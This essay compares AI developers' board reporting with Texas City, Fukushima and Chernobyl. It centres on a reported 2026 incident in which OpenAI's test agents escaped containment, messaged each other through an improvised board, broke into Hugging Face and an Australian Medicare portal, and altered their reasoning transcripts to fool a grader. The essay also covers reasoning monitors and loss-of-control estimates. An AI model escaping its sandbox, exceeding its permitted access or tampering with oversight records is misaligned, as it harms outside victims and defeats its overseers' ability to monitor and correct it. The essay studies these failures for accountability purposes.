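In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed computer environment, exchanged unauthorised messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was under way, but staff had seen earlier signs of the same behaviour, so there were warnings to pass on.

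The main account is a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

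The report gives no reason for that advice. One likely reason is that the evaluation was meant to make models attack software, so behaviour that would have been alarming elsewhere may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The staff also seem to have had no clear rule to follow. The changes OpenAI announced afterwards include a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and a clearer statement of who may pause a run. OpenAI also writes in its report that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", so each team could easily have assumed that the problem belonged to another.

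On 4 July the agents' activity disabled a piece of shared software. The next day, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to its maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

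The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but did not know by whom. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff made the connection only after another internal alert on 19 July, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

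The May observation came about six and a half weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. BP had years of warnings about Texas City, but the pattern is similar. At both companies, people in one part knew something that people in another part needed, and each repair dealt with the immediate fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team in May decided not to escalate the matter. This goes a little further than OpenAI's account, which establishes that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about it, but not that anyone chose not to tell them. OpenAI's own judgement differs between two documents published the same day. The technical report says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should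 have" and admits weaknesses in how staff escalated early signs.

### The employees' emails

Months before the breach, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange in September, and Business Standard carried the story in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

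The emails seem to have identified a real gap. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Employees had warned executives including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview by MIT Technology Review. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that employees also told The New York Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal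 channels for raising them, but recognises that it must improve faster. This general defence does not explain why the executives answered these two employees as they did.

The emails fit the competition view better than the theory of filters. People with the power to act received a specific warning and put the release date first, much as BP kept Texas City running after a senior executive had been warned. The May observation and the June alert fit the organisational view better, since the people who needed to connect them apparently never had both. Both kinds of failure happened at the same company in the same year, so neither view explains the whole incident.

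### Telling Australia

OpenAI's agents had also got into Australian government systems in June, including a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the agents accessed the portal on 18 June and that OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual records.

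OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and reported them through a general email address, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The 84 days therefore cover two failures. For at least six weeks the company did not know what its agents had done, and then for between 10 and 40 days it knew but had not told the government. By then it had been dealing with the Hugging Face incident for weeks, so it could hardly have thought the discovery unimportant. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly about the delay, and OpenAI apologised on 29 September for handling the matter badly, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

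The case supports part of the claim that AI harm can go unseen. Some of the harm went undetected for two months, whereas a refinery's managers would know of an explosion at once. But Hugging Face detected the attack on itself within days, so how soon anyone could learn from the harm depended partly on who the victim was and how closely it was watching.

### Slowing down

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. It then paused a major stage of training for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. In late September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models until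 it was confident of further safeguards.

This is evidence against a strong form of the competition view, because OpenAI gave up time in a race it was trying to win. But the public accident stopped much more than the private warnings of May and June, which did not stop the evaluations for long. By late August the company also faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Accidents do teach AI developers, then, but perhaps less by supplying new facts than by forcing them to act on facts that some employees already know. There are also limits to how much OpenAI will give up, since its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that it would not let itself fall far behind the leading edge.

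*Media Monitor* reports that Chen also described the known escapes as one cluster, involving a few models and a flawed testing procedure that OpenAI had since dropped. If so, the many breaches offer closer to one lesson than a dozen. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI disclosed another escape to the public internet, the first since it had taken preventive measures. A cause specific to OpenAI also would not explain similar trouble at other developers, which have their own procedures. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing, and 杨 adds Google.

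### Who investigated

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board could enter the site, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify. It cannot fine a company, and nobody can use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet. After a two-year investigation, it published a report that identified, by position, which executives had received particular warnings and when, so readers can trace how far the warnings got between the refinery and London.

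The two published inquiries into the Hugging Face incident had a narrower purpose. OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It had access to records that outsiders did not, and it was candid about several missed signals. But it chose what to publish, and its technical report mentions groups such as "an internal team" and "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" without saying who they were or whom they reported to. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

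METR conducted the other inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms of the work unusually frankly. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded what the internal team had seen in May. It could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

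METR studied the agents and provides far more information about them than OpenAI does. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. METR's remit did not cover the actions of OpenAI's staff, the company's safeguards or the company's own investigation. METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, a pressure that a government agency would not face. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

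The Baker panel, which BP set up, is a closer match for METR than the Chemical Safety Board is. But it interviewed more than 700 people, against METR's nine, and examined how the company was managed. BP also had a compulsory investigation alongside the voluntary one. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. European regulation may not fill the gap, because it may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Alabama's subpoena is legally binding, but a prosecutor looks for violations of the law, and a company under that scrutiny has good reason to say as little as it can.

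The public record contains almost nothing about the board's involvement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in July that its review had oversight from the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The technical report also mentions the committee, and adds that staff regularly briefed executives once the company understood the scale of the incident. But its chronology, though precise to the minute, has no entry for telling a director anything. It is also not publicly known whether the directors had heard about the May observation, the June alert or the two employees' emails before the breach.

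Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees took concerns about weak security to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (published in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Those concerns were about outsiders gaining access to the company's secrets, not about models escaping. They show that employees could take concerns to the board, but not that anyone did so in 2026. In the Texas City case, the public can read extracts from the papers given to BP's directors, but nothing comparable is available for OpenAI.

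### Evidence that can be altered

AI incidents leave better evidence than explosions do in one respect. Investigators at Texas City could not read what the operators had been thinking, but METR had about 1,300 transcripts in which agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. The transcripts show that some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and went ahead, while others refused.

But AI agents, unlike a corroded pipe, can interfere with the records used to inspect them. The agents extensively researched how to alter their transcripts, because they believed that an automated grader would read them and mark them down for cheating. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The falsified passages were obvious tests of the technique, and METR found no case in which an agent had used it to hide something important, though it could not rule one out. The researchers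 also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

The possibility that models will conceal near misses is a stronger reason than the shortage of accidents to think AI differs from other high-hazard industries. A board can learn from near misses only if people can see them, and the Hugging Face agents were noisy enough to crash the software they were using. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If later models become better at concealment, reports of near misses could fall while the danger grows, and directors could not tell from those reports whether the models had become safe.

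## Whether disputed evidence of risk changes what a board can be told

Experts can agree on how thin a refinery pipe has become, but they disagree about what an AI capability evaluation shows and whether a catastrophe is likely. On the difference view, this changes what managers can usefully tell a board. Withholding the pipe measurement hides a fact, whereas a manager who withholds one researcher's fear, which other researchers think mistaken, may only be doing the sorting that directors rely on. Directors who received every worry in a company of several thousand people could examine hardly any of them, and might learn no more than if they had received none.

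But corrosion is among the easiest industrial dangers to measure. Nuclear operators must also guard against earthquakes and floods that may come once in thousands of years, and experts often disagree about those. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had faced such a disagreement for almost nine years when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

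### TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres

In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters published a long-term assessment of the sea floor off the country's north-east coast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the trench there, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch.

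The evidence was thin. In a June 2025 judgment, the Tokyo High Court noted that the probabilities were based on three earthquakes in 400 years. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office would have preferred the headquarters not to publish, and they secured a warning in the preface about the limits of the data. In 2003 the headquarters graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

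TEPCO was using a different method, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published five months before the assessment. That method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima, and TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. In 2004 the society asked six seismologists to weigh the government's view, that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, against the view that only the places with past earthquakes were active. Two gave all the weight to the government's view, two split it evenly, and two gave 70% to the other view. The government's view received 60% on average.

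Early in 2008 TEPCO had a subsidiary calculate how high a tsunami would reach at its Fukushima plant if an earthquake like one that struck farther north in 1896 occurred offshore. The result was 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, so the water there would be 5.7 metres deep. A wall alone would have had to rise about 10 metres above that ground to keep the water out.

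### Who was told

On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the estimate to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, who had just become a managing director. The figure startled everyone from outside their group. The engineers' papers included the seismologists' 60–40 split. The engineers told Muto that there were no clear grounds for the view in the assessment, but that it could not be ruled out scientifically and the regulator's reviewers would expect TEPCO to use it. Muto asked for more detail and for work on possible defences.

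That summer Muto decided to refer the question to the Society of Civil Engineers, which would take about three years. Meanwhile TEPCO would use the old method in its report to the regulator. TEPCO had a practical reason for this as well as scientific doubts. In a paper for other power companies, its engineers admitted that they had no seismological data to refute the assessment, and said that accepting it would immediately require defences that nobody could build quickly. Staff at one of those companies, Japan Atomic Power, asked whether it was all right to put the matter off like this, but the company went along with the plan. It also fitted waterproof doors and built an embankment at its Tokai plant, finishing in September 2009. The court thought the waterproofing inadequate, but the work shows that a company could take some precautions before the experts agreed.

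Other TEPCO executives heard a much weaker version. At a meeting of senior management on 11 February 2009, a manager explained that updated data had raised the expected tsunami to 6.1 metres, so the pumps at two reactors needed to be raised. The head of the department responsible for nuclear equipment remarked that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres might come. Nobody asked who they were or what their view was based on. Eight months earlier, the estimate had been a calculation with a flood depth and a sketch of a wall, and seismologists had given most weight to its main assumption, but this meeting heard it only as something some people thought.

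Muto and several others at these meetings were directors as well as executives, so the estimate reached members of the board, but it is less certain whether it reached the board as a body. According to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a blog's copy of what appears to be a press report, Muto's superior Ichiro Takekuro also learned of the estimate, but the board did not discuss it. TEPCO's August 2011 chronology, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, lists the matter as still under consideration when the tsunami struck.

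The company said that month that it had run the calculation voluntarily, under severe assumptions and "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. This defence has some merit. The calculation used the conditions that would hit the plant hardest, and the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that came was not the one it had modelled. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, makes the 15.7-metre figure look more like a firm prediction than it was in 2008.

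TEPCO's probability estimates also changed. In 2004 its subsidiary estimated that the yearly chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 was slightly under one in 100,000. TEPCO ordered a new calculation in 2009, and at the end of March 2011 the subsidiary delivered a result about ten times higher, slightly under one in 10,000.

### How the courts disagreed

Japanese courts spent years considering whether TEPCO's executives could have foreseen the disaster. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them in 2019, and a higher court upheld the verdict in 2023. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. Newsday reported that the court found the 2002 assessment not reliable enough for them to have predicted such a tsunami. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. The legal scholar 前田 (2025),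 in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers the decision the expected result under earlier Japanese case law on negligence.

Shareholders had meanwhile sued five former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, or $97 billion. Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and held that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote possibility of an accident that could ruin the country. On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, and the shareholders appealed.

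The two civil courts read the state of the science in much the same way but drew opposite conclusions. The District Court thought the theories against the assessment were only conjecture, so TEPCO could not use them to justify doing nothing, according to *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit* by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. The High Court thought both the assessment's reasoning and the rival theories were hypotheses, so the assessment could not oblige TEPCO to act.

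The High Court also set a high standard of proof, because acting on the warning would have meant shutting the plant. It reasoned that if the directors had a duty to respond, they could not let the reactors run for the years it would take to build a wall, since a tsunami might come at any time. The same calculation showed flooding at TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, and the two plants together produced about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's region. The evidence therefore had to convince people who cared mainly about the power supply, as well as people who feared an accident. The warning did not meet that standard because it was rated C for confidence and seismologists disagreed about it.

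This may be a fair test of whether directors should pay damages, but not of whether someone should have told them. A warning can deserve an hour of the board's time even if it is too weak to justify closing two power stations. While the engineers' society deliberated, directors could also have taken steps short of closure, such as asking what protected the backup power supply. A better-informed board might still not have saved the plant. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan found the state not liable because it could not find that an order to protect the plant, based on the assessment, would have prevented the accident.

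Disputed evidence is therefore not unique to AI, but the dispute at TEPCO was fairly narrow. The seismologists disagreed about where certain earthquakes could happen, and each answer led to a tsunami height in metres that engineers could design a seawall for.

### What AI specialists disagree about

AI specialists disagree more widely. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He argues that AI systems may soon do AI research without people, which could speed up progress enormously, and that developers train agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Recent incidents, he adds, suggest this second danger is more than theoretical.

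Christiano's figures of 4% for the first year and 15% over three years imply that the yearly risk will rise to about 6% in the second and third years, since a constant 4% would add up to only about 11.5%. That may be reading too much into the figures, because Christiano offers them as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big the problem is, and does not claim to have a model that gives precise or stable estimates. TEPCO's staff could explain how they had arrived at 15.7 metres, so a critic could object to a particular step, whereas a critic of Christiano's 15% can dispute the argument for it but has no calculation to check.

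A board also cannot directly compare Christiano's figure with other people's. His was for losing control of AI within three years, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, was for extinction within a decade. The Japanese seismologists' answers, by contrast, could be compared because they addressed the same question.

A laboratory experiment can narrow a dispute about AI, but it may not settle it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a model's score on written questions, because the novices had to do the work by hand.

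The result is also easy to overread. If 10% of novices could complete the tasks unaided and AI help doubled this to 20%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about four times in ten. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI help had no effect. The models tested also dated from mid-2025, and a board reading the result in late 2026 would be deciding about much more capable ones.

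In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two risk thresholds for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A one-line report to directors that the model is below the threshold would be accurate, but it would omit this doubt about the tests, which applies to the next model as well.

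Older industries have more settled ways to turn such doubts into decisions. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites these limits but argues that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a company to base decisions on them alone. It recommends that developers rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, and use risk limits to help set those thresholds. The gap between the industries is smaller than it looks, though. Japan also had numerical safety goals for reactors, but the Tokyo High Court found that nobody could properly compare TEPCO's tsunami figures with those goals, because the method for estimating tsunami risk was unfinished.

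### Why the spread matters more than the consensus

Suppose a board must decide whether to release a model now or after more safety work. In this invented example, delay causes a loss of 1 unit, and the extra work would prevent a possible harm that would cause a loss of 30. Releasing now has an expected loss of 30 times the probability of harm, so delay is better if that probability is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. One expert estimates the probability at 1% and another at 15%.

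If managers pass on only the first view, the board compares an expected loss of 0.3 with a certain loss of 1 from delay, and releases the model. If it hears both views and weighs them equally, the risk is 8%, the expected loss is 2.4, and it delays. Delay is the better choice as long as the board gives the second view more than one chance in six of being right. If the extra work removed only half the risk, the break-even risk would rise to 6.7%, still below 8%.

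An accurate report of the consensus can still mislead a board. If four experts put the risk at 1% and a fifth puts it at 15%, a manager can truthfully write that most experts put it at about 1%. The board would then release the model, although the five estimates average 3.8%, which is high enough to justify delay. The one dissenting estimate can change the decision because the harm would be so much worse than the delay, as is usual with catastrophes.

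A board told only that the average risk is 8% also cannot tell whether the experts agree on 8% or are split between 1% and 15%. If they are split, a study might show which expert is right before the release. The board would then release if the risk were 1%, with an expected loss of 0.3 units, and delay if it were 15%, with a loss of 1. That averages 0.65, compared with 1 for delaying in both cases, so the study is worth up to 0.35 units. If both experts had said 8%, there would be no disagreement for a study to resolve. Even when the experts are split, the study is worth this much only if the release waits for it, whereas TEPCO ordered its study and kept the reactors running.

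All this assumes the board has a break-even point. In 2025 Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set the level of risk it would accept, so directors shown estimates from 1% to 15% would have had no agreed figure to compare them with. But Koessler and colleagues warn that setting a limit on risk may encourage people to produce artificially low estimates, and the easiest way to do that is to ask only the expert who says 1%.

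A break-even point would help with the overload that the difference view predicts. Managers could pass on any worry if the person raising it gives reasons and puts the risk above 3.3%, whether or not colleagues agree, and leave out the rest. But the rule filters out fewer worries as the stakes rise. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 30, the break-even point would fall to 0.01%, and almost any worry would qualify. For the worst outcomes, somebody still has to choose which worries the directors hear, and that person should not also be responsible for the release date.

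Showing someone how experts are divided does not guarantee a good decision. Muto saw the 60–40 split in June 2008 and took it as a reason to consult more experts. The executives at the February 2009 meeting had no indication that the larger figure came from TEPCO's own calculation, or that its main assumption had more expert support than the alternative.

### A respectable reason to wait

When BP's auditors found pressure vessels overdue for inspection, a manager who did not pass on the finding had little defence. If experts dispute an estimate of risk, however, a manager can withhold it on the grounds that they have not finished their work, and may sincerely believe this is a good reason. The High Court considered TEPCO's referral to the engineers' society a reasonable check on a surprising result, and none of the outside experts TEPCO consulted had objected. *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent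 Disasters Like Fukushima*, by the law professor Yoichiro Hamabe, argues instead that the executives had the information and went out of their way to find opinions that justified delay. Both accounts fit most of the facts, because executives would ask for another study whether they wanted the truth or more time.

Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to establish afterwards what a director heard. In court, Muto said that the briefing of 10 June had never reached the subject of tsunami defences. The former directors also denied that anyone had explained a higher tsunami estimate at an earlier meeting in February 2008, where the slides gave a figure of at least 7.7 metres. The High Court disbelieved them on both points. But it also found that the February explanation had only raised the issue and that nobody had approved a plan, and the minutes recorded no instructions.

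A researcher at an AI developer may raise a doubt about an evaluation only in a meeting, without writing it down. If the model later does harm, the manager who left the doubt out of the board's papers can truthfully say that most colleagues did not share it, and investigators may be unable to show how strongly the researcher expressed it. The judges in Tokyo could reconstruct the June briefing 17 years later partly because someone wrote a memo straight after it, listing the defences Muto had asked the engineers to study.

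## Whether security justifies keeping risk information from directors

TEPCO's engineers could show Sakae Muto every step of their tsunami calculation because nobody would have gained much by stealing it. A full account of what a dangerous AI model can do, and how, might be very valuable to a criminal or a rival. On the difference view, managers at AI developers therefore have a reason to keep risk information from directors that managers of refineries and coal mines never had.

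### The case for secrecy

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. Stolen training methods would help a rival build something similar. Details of dangerous abilities could help attackers, because a precise account of how a model broke into a test network is close to instructions for breaking into a real one.

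Companies that fear theft compartmentalise information, limiting it to the people who need it for their work. Each additional person who knows a secret adds some risk, but how much depends on how many people already know. Suppose, as an invented figure, that anyone who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 20 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.0%, and telling ten directors raises this to 3.0%. If 500 employees know it, the chance is already 39.4%, and telling the directors raises it only to 40.0%. Security is therefore a much better reason for withholding a secret from directors when 20 employees know it than when 500 do.

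Directors may also be more likely than employees to leak. Many have other jobs, sit on other boards or invest in companies that would profit from the secret, and some may read their board papers at home on their own computers. If each director were five times as likely to leak as an employee, telling all ten would raise the risk of a leak from the smaller project from 2.0% to 6.8%.

A criminal case from October 2026 suggests that an insider might target executives' conversations and meetings. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a hidden audio recorder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Prosecutors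 say the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

If these allegations are true, someone wanted to hear what OpenAI's leaders told one another, and board papers contain much the same material. But the suspect was an engineer, not a director, and a developer has thousands of employees and perhaps a dozen directors.

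### What OpenAI has restricted

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. The company had started doing this the year before, but sped up after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Employees could now see only the projects they were specifically cleared for, a practice that The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

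Some employees found OpenAI's security rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined its approach. It also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

Tents protect weights and training methods, but they would not have prevented distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anyone who can ask a model questions can collect its answers, however few employees know how it works.

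By late 2026, controls on access to sensitive work seemed looser than the 2025 reports suggest. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in one large repository. The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. AsiaOne reports that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

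Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI could have guarded a few projects closely and left many others open to most of its engineers. Security would be a plausible reason to keep directors out of the guarded projects, but hardly a reason to keep them out of the others. Secrecy may have kept information from OpenAI's directors, but none of these accounts describes the company refusing information to a director.

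### The shutdown flaw at Chernobyl

Refineries and coal mines have few secrets that matter to safety, but nuclear power has had many. When a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, its designers had known for more than two years about a flaw in its emergency shutdown system.

Operators controlled the reactor with rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator fully withdrew one of these rods, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. An emergency shutdown took 18 seconds to insert the rods fully, and as they moved down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so for a few seconds a shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

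Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The IAEA's 1992 reassessment, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), reprints a Soviet commission's account of what followed. The engineers proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many an operator could fully withdraw until that was done. The scientific manager of the reactor programme pointed out that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief designer's organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that restrictions would follow, but never imposed them, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many specialists believed that the conditions in which the flaw would matter could never arise, but almost exactly those conditions arose during the test that destroyed reactor 4.

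The IAEA advisers thought the flaw was probably decisive, though they could not be sure what had started the surge in power. They had not heard of it in August 1986, when Soviet experts came to Vienna to explain the accident and blamed the operators. Soviet experts first acknowledged the flaw the following year.

Secrecy does not fully explain this case. The designers notified the plants of the flaw in 1983 but did not make clear to operators how dangerous it was, and the Soviet commission thought the designers had not understood the danger themselves. Chornobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, mentions plans to upgrade such reactors that the authorities carried out slowly or not at all, which sounds more like BP's unfinished repairs than a state secret.

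An earlier accident is better evidence of concealment. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, although the specialists who reviewed the accident understood that the reactor's design was responsible. The people running the other plants did not learn the real causes.

Chernobyl belonged to the Soviet state and had no corporate board, so it offers no direct evidence about directors. The reactor's designers knew of the danger but its operators did not, whereas at Texas City the workers knew of the danger and head office did not grasp it. An AI developer that restricts information to separate projects could have either problem. For example, a director might learn of a weakness in a test environment while the staff running the next test did not, because they had no access to the earlier project.

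### How defence contractors decide who may know

American defence contractors have had to protect government secrets while answering to corporate boards for decades. Under the current rule, 32 CFR Part 117, a contractor can see classified information only if its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats hold security clearances. The senior manager must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and may not delegate accountability for them, so secrecy would not excuse the manager for being uninformed.

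Other directors do not always need clearance. If someone has the authority to influence the company's management or its classified work, the government either requires a clearance or lets the company exclude that person. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution and sends the government a copy. The resolution must affirm that the director will not see the secret material and holds no post from which they could harm the company's work on classified contracts. A board can also exclude someone from only the higher levels of secrecy. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* allows a new senior manager to start work before receiving clearance if a cleared employee takes over the secret part of the job.

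Under the resolution, directors may remain ignorant of secret work only if they cannot harm it. By the same principle, an AI developer's directors could remain ignorant of what a model can do only if they had no say in its release.

The rule also requires some contractors to have a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of the board. This applies when a foreign investor has enough ownership or influence that the company must sign an agreement to limit it. The members are cleared directors, including outsiders with no previous ties to the company or the foreign owner. They make sure that the company protects classified information and that someone investigates and reports violations. The security officer attends as their principal adviser, and management needs the chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. Government officials meet the committee at least once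 a year.

These arrangements largely resolve the concern about directors' outside interests. Under one type of agreement, a foreign owner may keep a minority of board seats, but the company must deny the owner unauthorised access to classified information. The company withholds secrets from directors with a conflict of interest and shares them with other directors.

Civil nuclear companies that hold classified information follow a similar rule. According to the NRC's *Key personnel*, the senior manager and the security officer must hold clearances, and the board must affirm any formal exclusion of other senior officials. So at least one high-hazard industry already allows companies to share classified information with only some of their directors.

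A government security committee exists to stop secrets from getting out, not to check whether a secret weapon is safe. The precedent therefore shows that a board can be trusted with secrets, but not that the directors who know them will ask the right questions. AI developers would also find the system hard to copy, because a company can't apply for its own clearance. A government customer or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for official work. A developer without such work would have to vet its directors privately.

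### A report in three parts

Most risk reports contain some details that directors do not need. Suppose a developer's security team finds that a new model can take over the control network of a simulated power company, and divides its report to the board into the method, the level of capability and the decision required.

An attacker would most want to steal the section on method, which contains the prompts, the software the model used and descriptions of two flaws in real equipment that the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

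According to the section on capability, the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Three of the five testers think a real network would be about as easy to attack. The other two think it would be much harder because a real company would have staff watching for intruders.

The last section sets out the decision. Managers plan to release the model in two weeks. The security team wants to wait eight weeks longer so the manufacturer can fix the flaws and engineers can strengthen the model's safeguards. The head of product thinks the safeguards are already good enough.

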